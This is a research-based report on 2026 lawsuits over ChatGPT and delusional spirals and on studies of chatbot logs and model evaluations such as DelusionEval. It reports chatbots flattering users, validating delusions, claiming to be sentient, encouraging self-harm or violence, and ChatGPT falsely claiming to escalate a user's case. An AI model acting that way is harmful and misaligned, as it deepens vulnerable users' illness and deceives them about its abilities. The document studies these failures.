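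The third and fourth claims repeat the first two as negligence, so Brooks must show that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. In the fifth, he accuses OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law of deceiving customers and practising psychotherapy without a licence, and asks for his subscription fees back. The psychotherapy argument fits his case loosely, since he went to ChatGPT for mathematics. He also seeks compensation and punitive damages.

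The lawyers argue that a safer design was possible because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book. The comparison is weak because a request for a book's full text is obvious from one message, while a delusion may build up over thousands of messages, many of which an enthusiastic amateur or a novelist could have written. The classifiers that Adler ran on Brooks's transcript are better evidence, because OpenAI already had them.

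Much of the complaint is about GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. It alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week. It also infers from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, which would miss a failure that appears only after days of conversation. The point about single questions is stronger than the one about the rushed launch, because Brooks's spiral began a year after the launch and his own lawyers say that updates had changed the product in between.

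Some passages in Brooks's complaint do not seem to be about him. They refer to "her" job and apartment, and at one point call the plaintiff "Allan Madden". His lawyers apparently reused text from Hannah Madden's complaint, so his is not reliable evidence that he lost his home.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's terms of use require disputes to go to private arbitration and limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. If the terms are enforced, there may be no jury trial. Brooks's lawyers argue that the terms are void because OpenAI put them behind a faint link above a large "Continue" button.

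### Why causation is hard to prove

Brooks's lawyers say that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in his crisis. It doesn't have to be the only factor, so an unrecorded vulnerability, of the kind Sarma thinks chatbot-linked delusions require, would not necessarily defeat the case. But the lawyers must connect his injury to a defect in ChatGPT, not just to his heavy use of it. They have to persuade a jury that a less flattering model would have let him lose interest or told him early on that the theory was empty. An expert could test how other models reply to his first messages, but that wouldn't show what Brooks would have done that May.

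The failure-to-warn claims require a similar guess about how Brooks would have responded to a warning. His lawyers say it would have made him more sceptical. OpenAI could reply that he was already sceptical, since he often asked for a reality check, and that he carried on anyway. The better argument for Brooks is that ChatGPT itself answered each time, whereas a warning from OpenAI would have come from outside the conversation, as Gemini's answer later did.

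The complaint also offers a biological explanation based on aberrant salience, the tendency to find great significance in neutral things, which researchers associate with disturbed dopamine signalling in psychosis. It says scientists believe some chatbot use produces this kind of signalling. The paper it cites is from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot be about ChatGPT users. The paper may support the link between salience and psychosis, but Brooks needs evidence linking chatbots to salience.

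The complaint also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this cannot fill that gap because it doesn't identify what caused the signs. Brooks's best evidence is still his transcript, a day-by-day record that few plaintiffs in a mental harm case can offer.

### The coordinated proceeding and newer suits

A week after the seven suits were filed, the lawyers asked California's courts to assign them to one judge, along with an earlier case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. They called chatbot litigation a "newly emerging mass tort", close to the phrase Brisson had used about his first plans. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, granted the request and covered twelve cases, because more people had sued by then. Judge Stephen Murphy recommended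 that the combined proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), be heard in San Francisco.

Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* says that the court "consolidated" Brooks's suit, but in a coordinated proceeding each plaintiff keeps a separate case. The cases share a judge, who can manage the exchange of evidence once and avoid contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which had sued for the estate of a murdered woman, opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned, which meant a delay for any plaintiffs who wanted to move quickly.

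The murdered woman, Suzanne Adams, was 83. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. His estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause that suit because of the bank's case in state court, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He wrote that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other.

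If causation can differ between two deaths in one house on the same day, it will differ among twelve coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate says he was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him, so its case is about whether a chatbot made an unwell man worse. Brooks says he was healthy. A ruling for one would not decide the other's case, though a ruling that ChatGPT counts as a product under liability law would help both. OpenAI's arguments over coordination and the federal suit were about where and when the courts should hear these claims, and did not address whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

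In October 2026 Jain's organisation, now called Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three more suits against OpenAI. Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that his philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him over three months that life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. The suits allege product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. The lawyers expect all three to join the coordinated proceeding.

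## What researchers found in the reports and chat logs, 2026

While the courts have to decide what ChatGPT did to particular people, researchers in 2026 looked for patterns across many such people. The Human Line Project supplied much of their material, providing written reports for one study and chat logs for another.

### The project's running count

The project had documented just over 240 cases by late November 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"*, which drew on BBC reporting, gave a total of 414 by early May 2026. Mills Rodrigo later put the number at almost 450.

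These figures amount to about 30 new cases a month up to November and slightly more afterwards. People may report an episode months after it happened, and press coverage prompts some who had kept quiet to report theirs, so the count may reflect publicity more than harm. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's changes of October 2025 made no difference.

### 185 reports read by clinicians

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London analysed forms that the project's website received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. The project removed names and contact details before sharing the forms. Of the 237 forms, 137 came from people writing about themselves and 100 from relatives, partners and others. After dropping duplicates, non-responses and forms with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand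 and 90 second-hand reports.

Pairs of clinicians marked each feature of a report as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published figures count only features marked "present". By that standard, 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%) described delusions. Others described anxiety, depression or compulsive use. The project's running total therefore counts people who say a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, whether or not the harm involved delusions.

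Of the 102 reports with delusions, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. The most common theme, in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious. Religious themes appeared in 18 and mystical ideas about technology in 17. New scientific theories, the kind of delusion Brooks had and the one the press has made best known, appeared in only 16.

The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 cases. The true number could easily be higher, because the form for relatives has no question about the chatbot's replies, and a parent may never have seen the conversation. Only three of all 185 reports described a chatbot challenging a belief.

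Social isolation was the most common outcome, in 105 of the 185 reports. Relationships broke down in 61 reports, 39 people were hospitalized (16 of them involuntarily), and 31 lost a job. Eight reports described recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms. Most mentioned neither, so these figures do not show how often people recovered.

The two clinicians in a pair often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion. Morrin and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people marking forms at random would sometimes agree:

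κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of reports and kappa was 0.52, which implies chance agreement of about 39%. They disagreed on 54 of the 185 reports, so the third rater's decisions strongly affected the total of 102. The disagreement is not surprising, because a few lines written months later may not show how firmly someone held a belief or whether anyone had offered them contrary evidence. Kappa was lower, at 0.35, for whether the episode was the first appearance of a new mental illness.

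### What relatives report and what users report

First-hand and second-hand reports also gave quite different pictures:

| Feature | First-hand reports | Second-hand reports |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Suspected first episode of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |

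Someone who has lost insight cannot easily report having lost it, which explains part of the gap between the first-hand and second-hand reports. Relatives may also write only about the worst cases, and their form asks directly whether the person withdrew from others. The two sets of reports also describe different people. The first-hand group had a median age of 30 and included 12 people under 18 and 13 who had used Character.AI. The second-hand group had a median age of 38 and included one person under 18 and two who had used Character.AI.

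Of the 95 people who described their own experiences, 52 (54.7%) reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis, although only eight had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. This suggests that earlier mental health problems were common in this group. The lower figure across all the reports, 32.4%, seems to support Brisson's view that many of those affected had no earlier problems, but it is less reliable because the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses.

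Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. The Human Line Project's own count is higher, probably because the project began collecting cases more than four months before the study's first form, continued after its last, and also hears from families in other ways. The researchers also excluded 52 forms. Relatives tick a box labelled "Deaths", with no separate one for suicide, so a brief report might not reveal how someone died. The researchers could not verify the four deaths or establish what part a chatbot had played in them.

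Only 86 reports gave the month the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI's sycophantic update and the introduction of cross-chat memory both came that April, but acknowledge that growing chatbot use could explain the timing. The way the project collected the forms could also produce the peak. Among reports that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months, so many people whose trouble began in December would not have been ready to write about it by 2 February.

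### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Chat logs preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote, so they don't depend on memory as written reports do. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The logs came through the Human Line Project, the Stanford-led team's own survey, and referrals from journalists. The team's recruitment page, SPIRALS, includes the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so its presence in all 19 people's logs reflects how they were selected.

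The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. It agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them (kappa 0.566), which was close to how often the people agreed with each other. The model was much less reliable on some codes. Kappa was 0.08, barely above chance, for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it was escalating his case.

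The paper puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures rely on a broad definition of sycophancy that includes simply summing up what the user said, which a good teacher might also do. A narrower and more worrying result is that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in all but one of the logs.

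After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but a user who is already infatuated would also stay longer and prompt more of them. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came, but that does not establish which explanation is right.

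The researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 expressed violent ones. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse with violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this appears to be the discouragement rate, since the introduction also gives the encouragement rate as a third.

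These figures all lack a comparison group because Moore and colleagues did not apply their codes to the logs of heavy users who came to no harm. They warn that many of the behaviours also occur in harmless conversations. The logs show how chatbots, most often GPT-4o, behaved during 19 spirals, but not which behaviours distinguish a spiral from an ordinary long chat.

### Newer models in the same conversations

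Much the same team then tested whether other models would have answered differently. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs. After each user message, they gave a model the conversation so far and asked for the next reply. They then returned to the original log for the next turn, so the tested model's reply never changed what the user wrote. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the replies for 16 of the behaviours from the first study.

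| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original logs | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Emotional or romantic attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Help with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | below 1% |

The original logs are a misleading baseline because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. Almost any second attempt would look better, and GPT-4o's did. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the second run of GPT-4o, and delusional content still fell by more than two-thirds. This evidence from outside OpenAI supports the company's claim to have improved its models.

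Some newer models from other companies did worse. Delusional content appeared in 64.1% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% of those from a version of Grok 4.20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, was among the least sycophantic and least delusional models, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

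A larger Qwen model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often justified bad replies by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but that, within the story, the user's love had made it alive, a distinction that a user who believed the story would not see.

The chatbots also performed worse as conversations grew longer. When the researchers added another 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, each extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. This matters for a conversation as long as Brooks's. The main test used at most 20 messages and no cross-chat memory, so it probably makes models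 look safer than they are after weeks of use.

### The same people and the same funders

The King's and Stanford studies and the press reports draw on overlapping sources, so their findings are not fully independent confirmation of one another. Both research teams obtained material through the Human Line Project. Some of the 19 people in the chat-log study had also given their logs to journalists and appeared in prominent stories, and *DelusionEval* reuses the logs of 18 users from that study. Some members of the support group, including Brooks, have also spoken to reporters and are suing OpenAI. Because the studies keep participants anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many people appear in more than one source.

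This may also have affected the findings. Nine of the 19 users in the Stanford-led study had new pseudoscientific theories, a much larger share than of the delusional cases in the King's study. People with such theories may be more likely to keep complete logs, as Brooks did, or to interest a journalist.

Brisson is a co-author of the King's study. He handled the data and helped edit the paper, while the King's researchers did the coding and analysis. He declares no payment linked to his role as the project's chief executive, and the project received no fee for the data. Two of the King's authors, Hamilton Morrin and Tom Pollak, have OpenAI funding for other mental health research. OpenAI and Google, which made most of the chatbots in the logs and also the models used for labelling, supported both Stanford-led studies. Both papers still reported serious failures in OpenAI's models.

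### How common the problem is

None of these studies can show how often chatbot use leads to delusion. Neither can OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though it is often used for this purpose. That is 560,000 of 800 million users, but any group of 800 million includes millions of people with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, and many of them will write to ChatGPT while they are ill. The estimate is compatible with ChatGPT harming none of the 560,000 or many of them. It could also miss isolated delusions like Brooks's.

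Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto instead analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. This let them calculate how often troubling conversations occurred without relying on people to come forward, but not what share of users had them. The 19 users in the Stanford-led study averaged about 250 conversations each, so a few people in long spirals could account for many of the troubling conversations. Transcripts also don't usually show whether the user later lost a job or went into hospital.

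The Danish review of psychiatric notes that Østergaard co-wrote covers patients who were already receiving psychiatric care, and whose doctors had written about the chatbot without any campaign asking them to. The review misses everyone who never saw a psychiatrist, as well as patients whose doctors did not think to ask about chatbots. It is better evidence than the project's forms that the problem exists outside the support group, but it cannot show how common the problem is among users in general.

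### Cause, amplifier or setting

Some psychiatrists suspect that the chatbot is often just the setting for an illness that would have developed anyway. People have long built delusions around new machines. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was connected to their beds by invisible wires. Sarma's patient with the showers fits this view, as does the high rate of earlier diagnoses among first-hand respondents in the King's study. Those diagnoses are limited evidence, because someone with a history of depression or anxiety was not necessarily going to become psychotic.

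The 1919 machine also never answered its patients. Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist, told the Pulitzer Center that people have long had delusions about machines, but that for the first time "the delusions are now happening with the machines". A chatbot can supply the next piece of a theory or explain away a brother's doubts. This supports the view that chatbots are amplifiers, which make an odd idea or the start of an illness firmer and longer-lasting. The chat logs and the effect of longer conversations in *DelusionEval* both fit this view. So does the typical case that the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre describes in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, in which someone talks to a chatbot for hours, often without sleeping or eating. But the studies measured what the chatbots wrote, and did not test whether varying the replies changed users' beliefs.

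Pierre thinks psychosis linked to chatbots is rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but he accepts that it can happen without them. The Pulitzer Center article describes a man called Jim who had a chaotic life but had never experienced psychosis or mania until he began talking to Grok. Cases like his cannot show whether a chatbot can start a psychosis in someone who was well, because the first episode of an ordinary psychotic illness would look the same.

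Amplification has the most support of these explanations. To test whether chatbots also cause new illness, researchers would need to follow people from before they became heavy users and compare them with similar people who rarely use chatbots. They could also check whether new cases are less common among users of models that do well on tests such as *DelusionEval*. The companies already have much of the data needed for the second approach, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.
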